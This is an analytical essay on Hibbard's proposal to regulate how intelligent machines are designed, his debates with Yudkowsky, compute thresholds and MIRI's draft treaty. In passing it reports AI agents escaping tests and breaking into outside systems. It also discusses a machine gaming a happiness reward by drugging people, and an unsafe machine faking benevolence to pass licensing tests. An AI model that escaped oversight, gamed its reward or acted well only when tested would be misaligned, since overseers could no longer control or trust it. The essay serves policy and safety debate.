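# Public education and public movements as a route to regulating the design of intelligent machines

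## The proposal and the background it needs

Bill Hibbard (2005) proposed keeping very intelligent machines safe through "public education about machine intelligence and creation of a broad public movement". Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who worked on scientific visualisation and machine intelligence, made the proposal in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, a short paper for a symposium on machine ethics. The movement would press democratic governments to regulate how engineers design intelligent machines, so that the machines serve everybody rather than a small group of owners. He also called for governments to fund research, so that projects following the rules advance faster than any that break them, and for treaties to extend both the rules and the benefits to the rest of the world.

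Hibbard (2002) had made a stronger claim three years earlier. In the abstract of the book chapter *Public Education and Control*, he argued that machines will serve the happiness of all humans only if the public understands the issues and takes control of the design. Someone could agree that an informed public would help but reject this claim because they think engineers, companies or a few officials could do the job without one.

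Hibbard used "superintelligence" to mean a machine that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, and his argument depends on that meaning. The word has since picked up others. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the bill defines superintelligence by a list of capabilities, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured computer systems without permission, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the machine down. A machine could do all of that and still be poor at much else. Later that month an executive order required US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which applies the word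 to AI systems however capable they are.

### Regulating design, as against use

A government can regulate a machine's use, meaning who may have it and what they may do with it, or its design, meaning the choices that determine its goals and how it learns.

One developer already applies a rule about buyers to its own products. On 9 November 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the companies' own announcements, Anthropic supplies it only to organisations that pass its checks and to some business customers. Governments also write rules of this kind. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the US Commerce Department had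 approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy one model of advanced Nvidia chip or to assemble servers with it. Such an approval determines who gets the chip but not what the buyer trains on it.

A rule about design would apply earlier, during training. Developers today train a large model on text and other data and then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the machine tries behaviours, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to repeat those that score well. Hibbard thought that a mind consists mainly of such processes. He was most concerned with what earns the reward and how much distant rewards count relative to immediate ones. He wanted the reward to be based on the long-term life satisfaction of all humans, with the future weighted heavily, so that machines would not learn to please people now in ways that harm them later.

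An invented example shows why the second setting matters. A companion chatbot's reply gives its user one unit of pleasure today and three units of unhappiness a week later. If the designer halves the weight of an outcome for each day of delay, the later harm counts for 3 × 0.5⁷, or about 0.02. The total is about +0.98, and the machine learns to give the reply. If the designer takes off only 1% a day, the harm counts for 3 × 0.99⁷, or about 2.8. The total is then about −1.8, and the machine learns not to give it. A rule about design could change this discount, but a rule about who may buy the chatbot would not.

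Recent laws mostly fall somewhere between the two. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a New York law, due to take effect in June 2027, that restricts emotionally manipulative or sycophantic chatbot responses to minors. The law governs how a system behaves and lets the developer decide what to reward in training to get that behaviour. California's Senate Bill 53, which covers the largest models, takes a different approach. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An analysis for a California State Assembly committee says that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks. A company could therefore comply by publishing and following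 a sound plan against mass casualties, even if it rewarded its model for keeping users hooked.

### Six claims in one

Hibbard's proposal combines six claims. A reader can accept some and reject others, and the evidence on each comes from a different source.

1. People can come to understand the issue. Hibbard listed nine clusters of threats and opportunities that would compete for attention, from total unemployment to addictive virtual reality, so "the issue" is really several. Somebody may grasp one of them and never have heard of the rest.

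2. They can come to care enough. Political scientists use the word salience for how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. Nearly everybody may favour a safety rule while hardly anybody votes on it. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, 56% of voters in an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. On its face that is very high salience. But the question joined two subjects, and a voter angry about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as a voter afraid of superintelligence.

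3. Pressure becomes law. A public movement is sustained collective action by many people and groups to change policy, through protest, lobbying, voting and persuasion. A poll result is not one, and even a large movement has to get past committees, vetoes, courts and organised business. A month after the midterms the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported. A month is too short to judge by. The new Democratic majorities in Congress will also face a president of the other party.

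4. The law reaches design. Campaigners can win a statute and still miss, if what they win is a duty to file reports or a limit on sales. A law that does reach design also needs inspectors who can tell what a developer's training rewards.

5. Public money keeps regulated projects ahead. A regulated effort is a development project that works under the rules. An outlaw effort evades them or works where they do not reach, which may mean abroad, or merely below the size at which the law applies. If the rules cost time or performance, the outlaw gains unless somebody makes up the difference. California's law contains a small gesture in this direction, a consortium to plan a public computing cluster.

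6. Other countries join. Hibbard expected liberal democracies to build the first intelligent machines, which would have made a treaty among friends worth a good deal. Chinese companies now compete near the front. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that Brussels has its eye on a global AI deal after the American elections.

The proposal can survive the failure of some of these six claims. Voters may start to care about AI after a frightening accident while understanding little about it, and legislators may act on that fear before anyone has organised a movement. If all six claims had to hold, and each independently had an 80% chance, the proposal would succeed about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

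Public research funding is a different case because, without it, successful regulation could do harm. A strict design law could slow careful developers while those who ignore it get ahead, leaving the world with a worse machine than if there were no law. Hibbard paired regulation with research support for this reason. He also conceded that the plan could fail if machines go from their first public impact to superintelligence so quickly that an informed public forms too late to decide anything.

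### Who builds frontier systems, and what binds them

A frontier developer is a company or project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. Computation is easier to measure than capability, so California and New York both use a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies. The threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both a model's original training and its later refinement. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York reserves its heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. California does the same. The compute threshold is a rough proxy for danger, because the amount of computation used to make a model has no fixed relation to what the model pursues. California's legislators also acknowledged in the law itself that models from smaller companies,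 or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and need more legislation.

Four American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had launched 44 major models in 2026 by 18 November, according to the Hindi daily Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), and the Chinese company Alibaba released a new top model, Qwen4-Max, that same month. In the United States, these companies are bound by state law. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) calls the three together a de facto national standard for reporting on safety and critical incidents. The federal government has sought to override state laws with a national rule, which is known as pre-emption, but so far only through an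 executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable models to have outside experts test them, to monitor them after release and to report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Beyond these laws, oversight is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, and both, along with Google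 and Microsoft, have agreed to let a US government centre review their models.

A difficult case tested the EU's regulatory powers almost immediately. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that its model had attacked three organisations during tests. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), from the Portuguese business newspaper ECO, reports what Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that November. She said that the companies do file incident reports, but that the Commission lacks an overall view and had learnt of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic,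 OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings against both companies, though a Commission spokesperson said that it had sent only requests for information.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers a model still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply during tests unless the model gets out and affects the European market. If so, the law applies too late for Hibbard's purpose, because developers choose a machine's goals well before it reaches any market.

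### Four views of what the public should do

Hibbard thinks the public should build a movement to regulate the design of superintelligence while letting developers continue to work towards it. Supporters of a ban want a movement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, because they do not trust rules to make it safe. Campaigners on present harms want a movement about what AI is already doing to jobs, children and neighbourhoods, and they can point to the more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres that American voters passed in November 2026. Sceptics of mass mobilisation expect public pressure to produce bad rules or none, so they would leave the work to specialists who deal directly with governments and developers.

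## Hibbard's case for a public movement, and the dispute of 2003

Hibbard's argument begins with the claim, in his 2005 paper, that intelligence is the ultimate source of power. As a practical measure of intelligence, he uses the number of people a mind can know well, which is about 200 for a human. A large enough machine could know everybody, talk with all of them at once and learn how each person influences the others, so whoever directed it could predict and manipulate markets and elections. He also thinks people have roughly equal rights partly because they have roughly equal intelligence. *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) compares ordinary people in a world of far more intelligent minds to children, whom adults leave out of serious decisions.

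It therefore matters whose aims the machines serve. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, expected the most powerful ones to run on $5 billion computers, not the $5,000 ones on researchers' desks. Companies and governments would own these computers, and he expected companies to have the machines learn to pursue profit and governments to have them learn to pursue political or military power. Many researchers would want to serve everybody, but they would publish or sell their ideas, or a government would seize them.

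Hibbard (2005) supported his point about seizure with a case from his own state in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977, and the US government threatened him with prison if he continued or publicised the work. Hibbard added that a flood of publications on cryptography followed and the government more or less gave up, which weakens the example.

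Hibbard also wrote that in a democracy, the popular will determines policy on issues the public cares about, while special interests usually get their way on the rest by lobbying. Political scientists have since tested this claim at length. Because the owners of intelligent machines will have plenty of money for lobbyists, he concluded, only a strong public movement could "coerce" them into building machines that serve everyone.

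This explains why an indifferent public would get rules that suit the owners, but it does not show that an interested public would get good ones. Hibbard supports that second claim by comparing democracies with authoritarian governments, which he thinks do worse on war, famine, disease and poverty. He may be right, but a democracy can also leave a technical matter to an expert agency that few voters have heard of, and the comparison has no bearing on that choice.

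### Between a ban and no rules

In a 2000 *Wired* article, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, asked society to give up intelligent machines, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Hibbard answered that the benefits would be too hard to resist, as Joy partly admitted, and that advancing technology would make a ban ever easier to evade. He added that superintelligent machines built under regulation would be good at finding outlaw projects. The safest course was therefore to build regulated machines before an outlaw project unexpectedly succeeded. When the environmental writer Bill McKibben also called for a prohibition, Hibbard (2006) wrote in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that a complete ban would be shameful because the technologies could greatly improve people's lives.

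The point about evasion also counts against Hibbard's plan, because a project that can hide from a ban can also hide from inspectors. His plan differs from Joy's because he expects a regulated machine to be built first and then help with the policing, so the case against a ban depends heavily on the regulated effort finishing first.

Hibbard also faced opposition from many transhumanists (people who want to improve on human nature by technical means), who regarded any rules as an interference with their rights. He replied that nearly everyone accepts regulation of dangerous machines such as artillery and automatic weapons, and that superintelligent ones are at least as dangerous. Few people shared this position, even among those who took superintelligence seriously. In May 2006 he complained that the Singularity Summit, a conference on the subject, had no speaker in favour of regulation.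 The sociologist James Hughes (2006) replied the same day that he strongly agreed the approach had received too little attention.

### The exchange of May 2003

The sharpest opposition came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that wanted to work out how to build what it called Friendly AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its guidelines, the institute predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". It also thought they would be unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the safety problem. Hibbard attacked both claims in his critique of 9 May 2003. He wrote that history shows the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals.

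Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's research fellow, replied within a day on two mailing lists. Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, thought that Hibbard had misidentified the danger. Few people want to destroy the world, but they may do it by accident. He argued that a company that tries to build a machine devoted to its profits will get one that does something else, possibly fatal, because nobody there knows how to give a machine any goal reliably. People who quarrel about which values to install are, he wrote, "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who did learn how to install values could install fair ones, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would choose anything mean.

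If Yudkowsky was right, law could do little. He said that he could write no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written the guidelines themselves. He also thought it hopeless to enforce Friendly AI on someone opposed to it. He listed and rejected six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required, among them that officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe, and that no machine will rapidly improve itself. But he conceded that if officials could understand the relevant settings, and if those settings led to outcomes that citizens dispute, he might write the whole matter off as ordinary politics.

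Hibbard (2003), replying on 11 May under the same subject line, denied holding several of the six views. On the question of inspection, he pointed to nuclear power, where the public expects government workers to judge complex designs. He wrote that he had never claimed regulation would guarantee safety, only that without a broad movement "unsafe AI is a sure thing". Later that month he put the probability of unsafe AI without such a movement at close to 1. He offered no calculation, and the figure seems to rest on the owners' motives.

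Selfish motives can make accidents more likely. Hibbard (2003) warned on 26 May that even well-meaning institutions may fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish reasons. OpenAI had nothing to gain from its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, so that was an accident of the kind Yudkowsky feared. Yet a company racing its competitors has a reason to tolerate more accidents than the public would. Regulation could make such a company more careful, which would help if it lacks care, but would help much less if, as Yudkowsky believed, nobody yet knows what a careful developer should do.

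In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard asked the Institute in return how anyone would enforce its strict constraints on AI design if not through government. Knowing how to build a safe machine does not stop someone else from building an unsafe one. As far as he could tell, the Institute planned to build the first machine itself, ahead of Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense, and he thought it very unlikely to succeed. Yudkowsky has since come to support a government-enforced ban.

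### How much time the public gets

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, thought much of the dispute depended on how fast AI would develop. In a message Hibbard quoted, Goertzel distinguished a hard takeoff, in which one project has a radical insight and its machine then improves itself, from a soft takeoff, in which true AI arrives gradually. Government regulation and careful peer review could matter in a soft takeoff, but a hard one would leave little room for either. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find reassuring.

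Hibbard expected a soft takeoff. He thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and that years or decades more would pass before the singularity, his term for the point at which machine intelligence increases explosively. His main reason was that judgement comes from experience. Humans take decades to mature, and a superintelligent machine might learn faster but would have much more to learn. He also thought that a project in an open society could not stay secret for long, because somebody would talk. In *Open Source AI* he added that people would get to know lesser machines first, through conversation and household robots, and would start to think seriously about what was coming.

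Part of that forecast has held up well. Hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots before anybody had built a superintelligence, and legislators began to act about twenty years after Hibbard wrote. His plan also depends on the interval between machines of roughly human ability and machines far beyond it, which still lies ahead. That interval must be long enough for a movement to form, win a law and see inspectors hired. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. If the interval lasted only two years, a law proposed at its start would, at that pace, become enforceable three years too late.

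In 2003, Hibbard thought it would be counter-productive to regulate intelligent machines yet, because nothing in the laboratories came close to real intelligence. By 2005, he was urging people to create a public movement without delay. These positions are consistent only if a movement can last for years before it has a law to demand.

### The draft rule

On 26 May Yudkowsky asked for "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a good outcome. He said that no advocate of AI regulation had yet been able to name one. Hibbard (2003) replied three days later, warning that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement and that professionals would have to improve on his attempt.

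Hibbard proposed that any artifact that learns, and that can carry out at least N mathematical operations a second, must have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value, meaning the only thing that earns it reward at the start. By learning he meant that the system's responses to inputs change over time. Experts in human behaviour would train an algorithm to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and its score would serve as the measure of happiness. He guessed at 10¹⁵ for N, hoping to cover anything much more intelligent than a human but not work such as weather prediction. People could apply to exempt learning systems that needed more speed for some mundane purpose, subject to inspection, and courts would settle disputes.

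He sketched a strict version of enforcement and a looser one. Under the strict version, only a government project could develop learning machines above the limit. He compared it to the Manhattan Project and imagined it having several competing designs and enough money to draw talented people away from outlaw efforts. Under the looser version, private projects could also work above the limit if they held a licence, accepted inspectors embedded in their design teams, and convinced those inspectors that they complied. In both cases the national academies of science and engineering would oversee the reviews.

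The police would look for outlaws through their hardware and their experts. There are few chip factories, so Hibbard suggested that manufacturers build a detector into every chip faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit. If too many of these chips were working together on one problem without an inspection certificate, they would shut down. Alternatively, the government could restrict the fastest chips to inspected computing centres. Outlaw teams would also need experts, and experts take bribes and quarrel, so the police could recruit informers. International treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above the limit, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections.

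Hibbard's answer meets Yudkowsky's challenge reasonably well. It identifies who must comply, what they must do and who checks, although it sets no penalty. It is unclear whether it would have improved anyone's chances.

### Testing the number

Hibbard's limit of 10¹⁵ operations a second was 25 times the speed of the facility he cited in 2003 as an example of the sort of place where machine intelligence would first appear. A single chip now reaches that limit. Nvidia rates its H100, on sale since 2022, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training, and its later B200 at more than twice that. Hibbard also set a lower limit for chips, above which his shutdown detector would be compulsory. A PlayStation 5, at about 10¹³ operations a second, runs at ten times even the more lenient of his two settings for that limit.

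The draft also leaves "operation" undefined, a loophole that a company's lawyer would quickly find. In the 64-bit arithmetic that engineers usually use to rank supercomputers, the same H100 performs fewer than 10¹⁴ operations a second, comfortably under the limit.

Current laws instead count the total computation used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in California and New York, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Dividing each total by Hibbard's speed gives the time a machine running at that speed would take to reach it, which shows how far apart the rules are.

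| Rule | What triggers it | Time for a machine at 10¹⁵ operations a second to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's draft | 10¹⁵ operations a second | Immediately |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations in training | About 317 years |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ operations in training | About 3,170 years |

Performing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take nearly 12,000 chips running nonstop at the H100's rated speed, and in practice two or three times as many. The American laws therefore apply only to very large projects, whereas the draft, if it were in force today, would apply to a university department with one good graphics card.

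An inspector can check a machine's speed before training begins, which suits a rule about design, but an outlaw can stay under a speed limit and run the machine for longer. A limit on total computation prevents this, but it doesn't stop a developer who finds a way to get the same ability from less computation. Hibbard saw this danger. His "wild cards" included a project that reached human-level intelligence at only 10¹¹ operations a second, and he concluded that any strategy would have to be adaptable, but the draft contains no procedure for changing its limit.

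The definition of learning also fits current practice poorly. Developers now train a model and then usually sell it in a fixed form, so the version the public uses might fall outside the rule. That may not matter much, since the choices Hibbard cared about are made earlier. The word "only" is a bigger problem, because large models get most of their ability from learning to predict text, which doesn't involve happiness. In 2005 Hibbard himself wrote that intelligent machines would need a separate reward for accurate prediction to learn how the world works, a reward that his draft, read literally, would forbid.

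### Testing the reward

Yudkowsky criticized the happiness score. In a passage that Hibbard (2003) quoted on 30 May, Yudkowsky said that a drug producing euphoria would satisfy it, and so would "quintillions" of microscopic mannequins with happy expressions. The danger was that the design would appear to work as long as the machine lacked the power to do anything so drastic.

The difficulty is that such a score comes from an algorithm trained on recordings of people whom experts have labelled happy or unhappy. Happy faces and good lives usually go together, so an algorithm that has learned only about faces will still label nearly all of them correctly. A machine rewarded according to the score will then look for whatever raises it most, including situations that no expert labelled. Suppose the algorithm gives a contented person 0.7 and a drugged, beaming one 0.99. A machine choosing what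 to do for a thousand people would earn 700 by improving their lives and 990 by drugging them.

Hibbard answered that a machine fooled by this would not be intelligent. He argued that a real mind learns a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and addiction. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. When Yudkowsky later imagined a galaxy covered in tiny smiley faces, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory in *Reply to AIRisk*, because it required a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

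Yudkowsky's rebuttal, *Magical Categories*, starts with an old and possibly apocryphal story about an army that trained a program to spot camouflaged tanks and found that it had learned to spot cloudy days. Telling any two photographs apart is trivial, but sorting new ones into the category the trainers had in mind is much harder. A superintelligent machine could know that a doll is not a person and still collect reward for the doll, because knowing this does not change what it is rewarded for. Hibbard's analogy with his wife also fails here, because he already cared about her, whereas the designer has to make the machine care.

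In his 2008 article, Hibbard proposed that machines keep relearning how to recognise people and their emotions, with general human agreement as the reward. This would correct many accidental errors, but a sufficiently powerful machine could manufacture that agreement.

Hibbard (2014) eventually conceded, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, that his original proposal, first published in 2001, might lead machines to alter humans so that they express more happiness. His revision has the machine judge people's later lives by their present values. Let L be a person's later life and u the value, from 0 to 1, that the person puts on it. A machine that maximises u(later)(L), the value the person will give that life later, can gain by changing the person. The revised machine maximises u(now)(L), the value the person gives it today, so it cannot gain this way. In the example, a thousand undrugged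 people might rate the contented life at 0.7 and the drugged one at 0.05, so the drug now scores 50 and the help still scores 700.

To get those verdicts, the machine would build a model of each person, let the model explore a simulated future, and have it rate that future. Hibbard would also have the machine periodically update its record of people's values, so that it did not hold humanity to outdated ones. The fix removes one incentive to manipulate people, but it depends on an accurate model of every human being, and any working machine could only approximate its mathematical definition.

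A legislature that had adopted the 2003 draft would have mandated a reward that its author later found unsafe. This is a strong argument against writing values into a statute, and Yudkowsky deserves credit for seeing the problem early. It is a weaker argument against inspection, because a law can require developers to prove that a design is safe without specifying the design. But if nobody knows how to prove it, an honest inspector will refuse every licence, and Hibbard's middle way becomes a ban until the science improves.

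### Testing the inspectors

Somebody on the list had objected that government employees are too stupid to understand advanced designs. Hibbard called this an ignorant prejudice and pointed to the scientists of the Manhattan Project. A more serious objection was that rules would slow down only those who obey them. Hibbard replied that outlaws would be slower still, since they would have to hide their computers, staff and network connections. He also expected the government to spend on a scale that no outlaw could match; the annual US defence budget was then about $400 billion. Economists have since modelled whether public money would buy such a lead.

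Two of Hibbard's other positions make the inspectors' job harder. *Open Source AI* argues that developers should publish their designs, so that many people can search them for errors and the public can trust what it sees. Outlaws could read the designs too, but Hibbard accepted this risk because he expected competent and benign people to build better machines and use them to restrain the rest. The same paper also rejects nuclear and biological weapons as analogies for AI. Hibbard argued that those who control such weapons lose by using them, whereas a small group that used AI selfishly would grow richer and stronger. If so, AI inspectors would have a harder task than the nuclear inspectors he had proposed as a model, because even the governments that nuclear inspectors watch have reason not to use the weapons they might build.

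In Luke Muehlhauser's 2015 interview *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard observed that the main US banking law of 1933 ran to 37 pages and its 2010 counterpart to 848, partly because the banks' lawyers had worked to lighten the burden on them. He expected AI companies to do the same with the help of their own machines. This is close to Yudkowsky's prediction of unworkable law, but it adds an explanation of how the law would become unworkable. Hibbard's remedy was still an educated public, which he credited with making cars safer.

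### What became of the ideas

Later writers mostly addressed one part of Hibbard's plan at a time. According to *regulation and ai risk*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, Yampolskiy and Fox suggested in 2012 that review boards vet AI research as they already vet medical research. McGinnis had argued in 2010 that governments should fund safe projects instead of regulating, partly for fear of an arms race. Kaushal and Nolan warned in 2015 that rules would give a speed advantage to any project willing to get around them. Hibbard had wanted public funding to solve this problem.

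Other parts of the proposal, besides a threshold based on computation, have since come before governments. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models but lets them do the testing themselves. The EU's voluntary code of practice commits developers who sign it to independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions. Both are weaker than having inspectors sit with the design team. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable systems, and that same month he and two colleagues proposed an international body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, though its purpose was to reach human-level AI before China rather than to make the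 result safe. The United States restricts exports of fast chips, and a 2025 Senate bill, the Chip Security Act, proposed that exported chips be able to reveal their location. Neither measure would shut down an uninspected cluster. None of the EU, California or New York laws prescribes what a developer must reward, which is the subject of the draft's central sentence.

Hibbard's wider position, that the public should press for rules while development continues, has supporters today. Encode, a youth-led American group, campaigns for duties on frontier developers and co-sponsored California's Senate Bill 53. Hibbard put education first when most people knew of intelligent machines only from science fiction. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, argued in late 2026 that concern about AI is already widespread but lacks salience. If that is right, a campaign that only makes more people worried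 will change little, and organisers would do better to persuade those already worried to vote on the issue.

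## Two other aims for a movement: a ban, and protection from present harms

Supporters of a ban and people campaigning against AI's present harms agree with Hibbard that a mass movement on AI is needed, but they think he gave it the wrong goal.

### Joy's case for giving up the technology

Bill Joy (2000) cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that humanity faces at least a 30% risk of extinction, and called for a ban after rejecting two other ways to escape that risk. Settling other planets, he argued, would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the settlers. Developing shields against runaway machines or microbes would be at least as dangerous as the threat. He concluded that people had to hold back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", which he called relinquishment.

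Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for any other country. The United States had realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. Conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. He saw a similar danger in intelligent machines, because anyone can copy an idea.

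The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, and the convention still has no inspectors. Joy did expect verification to be difficult, and more so the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure, and governments could confine bomb research to national laboratories. Companies, however, would develop robotics commercially, alongside products nobody wants to ban. Joy therefore called for inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protections for trade secrets so that companies would accept inspectors, and scientists willing to report their own employers.

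### How MIRI came to want a halt

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first opposed Joy as firmly as it opposed Hibbard. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky objected to Joy's claim that "we" must give up a technology. If humanity were united enough for that, he argued, it could end world hunger more easily. At best, most countries would ban AI while computers kept getting cheaper. AI would then come within reach of governments that ignored the ban, smaller groups, and eventually "a lone hacker in a basement". He added that a ban would drive projects out of public view and stop researchers from sharing ideas about safety. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues still thought that the benefits of AI, and the competitive advantage it offers, would make a restrictive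 treaty hard to enforce.

MIRI changed course in 2023 for two reasons, according to the account it published in January 2024. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because its leaders judged that their own research push, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". The public had also taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. By December 2024, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research internationally.

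Changes in hardware had meanwhile made a halt more practical. In 2010 Yudkowsky and his colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem awaiting a new insight, which inspectors could not have monitored. The systems of the 2020s instead depended on large clusters of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Someone working alone could still try to build such a system, but for now would need a very large amount of hardware.

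### Why supporters of a ban reject design rules

In 2001, Yudkowsky did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would also guarantee a friendly machine. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code built from separate, well-defined parts. A programmer who does not understand modularity will write code that looks modular but probably isn't. He took this as a reason to leave the best researchers alone. The same argument now supports a different conclusion. MIRI thinks the researchers do not know how to make a safe machine either, so it wants them to stop.

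Modern training makes the problem worse. An inspector can confirm that a developer rewarded a machine for honesty without learning whether the machine values honesty. Testing its behaviour may not settle the matter. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe machine might imitate benevolence until it is powerful, knowing that people would otherwise destroy it. A safe machine would pass a licensing test of 10,000 situations, but so would an unsafe one that recognised the test. An inspector who thought the two equally likely beforehand should still think so after a machine behaves well in every situation.

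MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), starts from the thesis of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that building superintelligence with anything like present methods leads to human extinction. Some at MIRI were less sure that research had to give way to campaigning. In a footnote to the 2024 account, Lisa Thiergart wrote that MIRI should put more effort into safety standards and into working out how to regulate with measurements, research that a design law would need.

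One can argue for a ban without being as pessimistic as MIRI. As long as nobody can show that a design is safe, Hibbard's licensing would also amount to a ban, but an impatient company could get around it more easily. The company would need only one mistaken or frightened inspector, whereas lifting a ban would require it to win a public political decision.

But a ban only postpones the inspector's problem. MIRI wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and it conceded in 2024 that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to proceed. Soares has suggested avoiding the question by enhancing human intelligence or copying human brains into computers, then letting smarter people take over. Anyone who finds that unappealing will still need a way to judge designs.

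### What the draft treaty would do

MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025, two years after *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a similar moratorium. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would begin between the United States and China, with other countries joining later. Signatories would not build superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction work towards it. The draft limits computation because nobody can directly measure progress towards superintelligence.

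Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to move to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory owns about that many. The table shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster would take to reach each of the draft's limits at its full rated speed, assuming each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Operations | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
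|---|---|---|
| 10²² in training | Report the run and get inspectors' approval | About 7 days |
| 10²³ in refining an existing model | Forbidden | About 72 days |
| 10²⁴ in training | Forbidden | About 2 years |

By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, starting with GPT-4, so the draft would ban training GPT-4 again. California's threshold is a hundred times higher than the draft's, and developers who cross it only have to plan and report.

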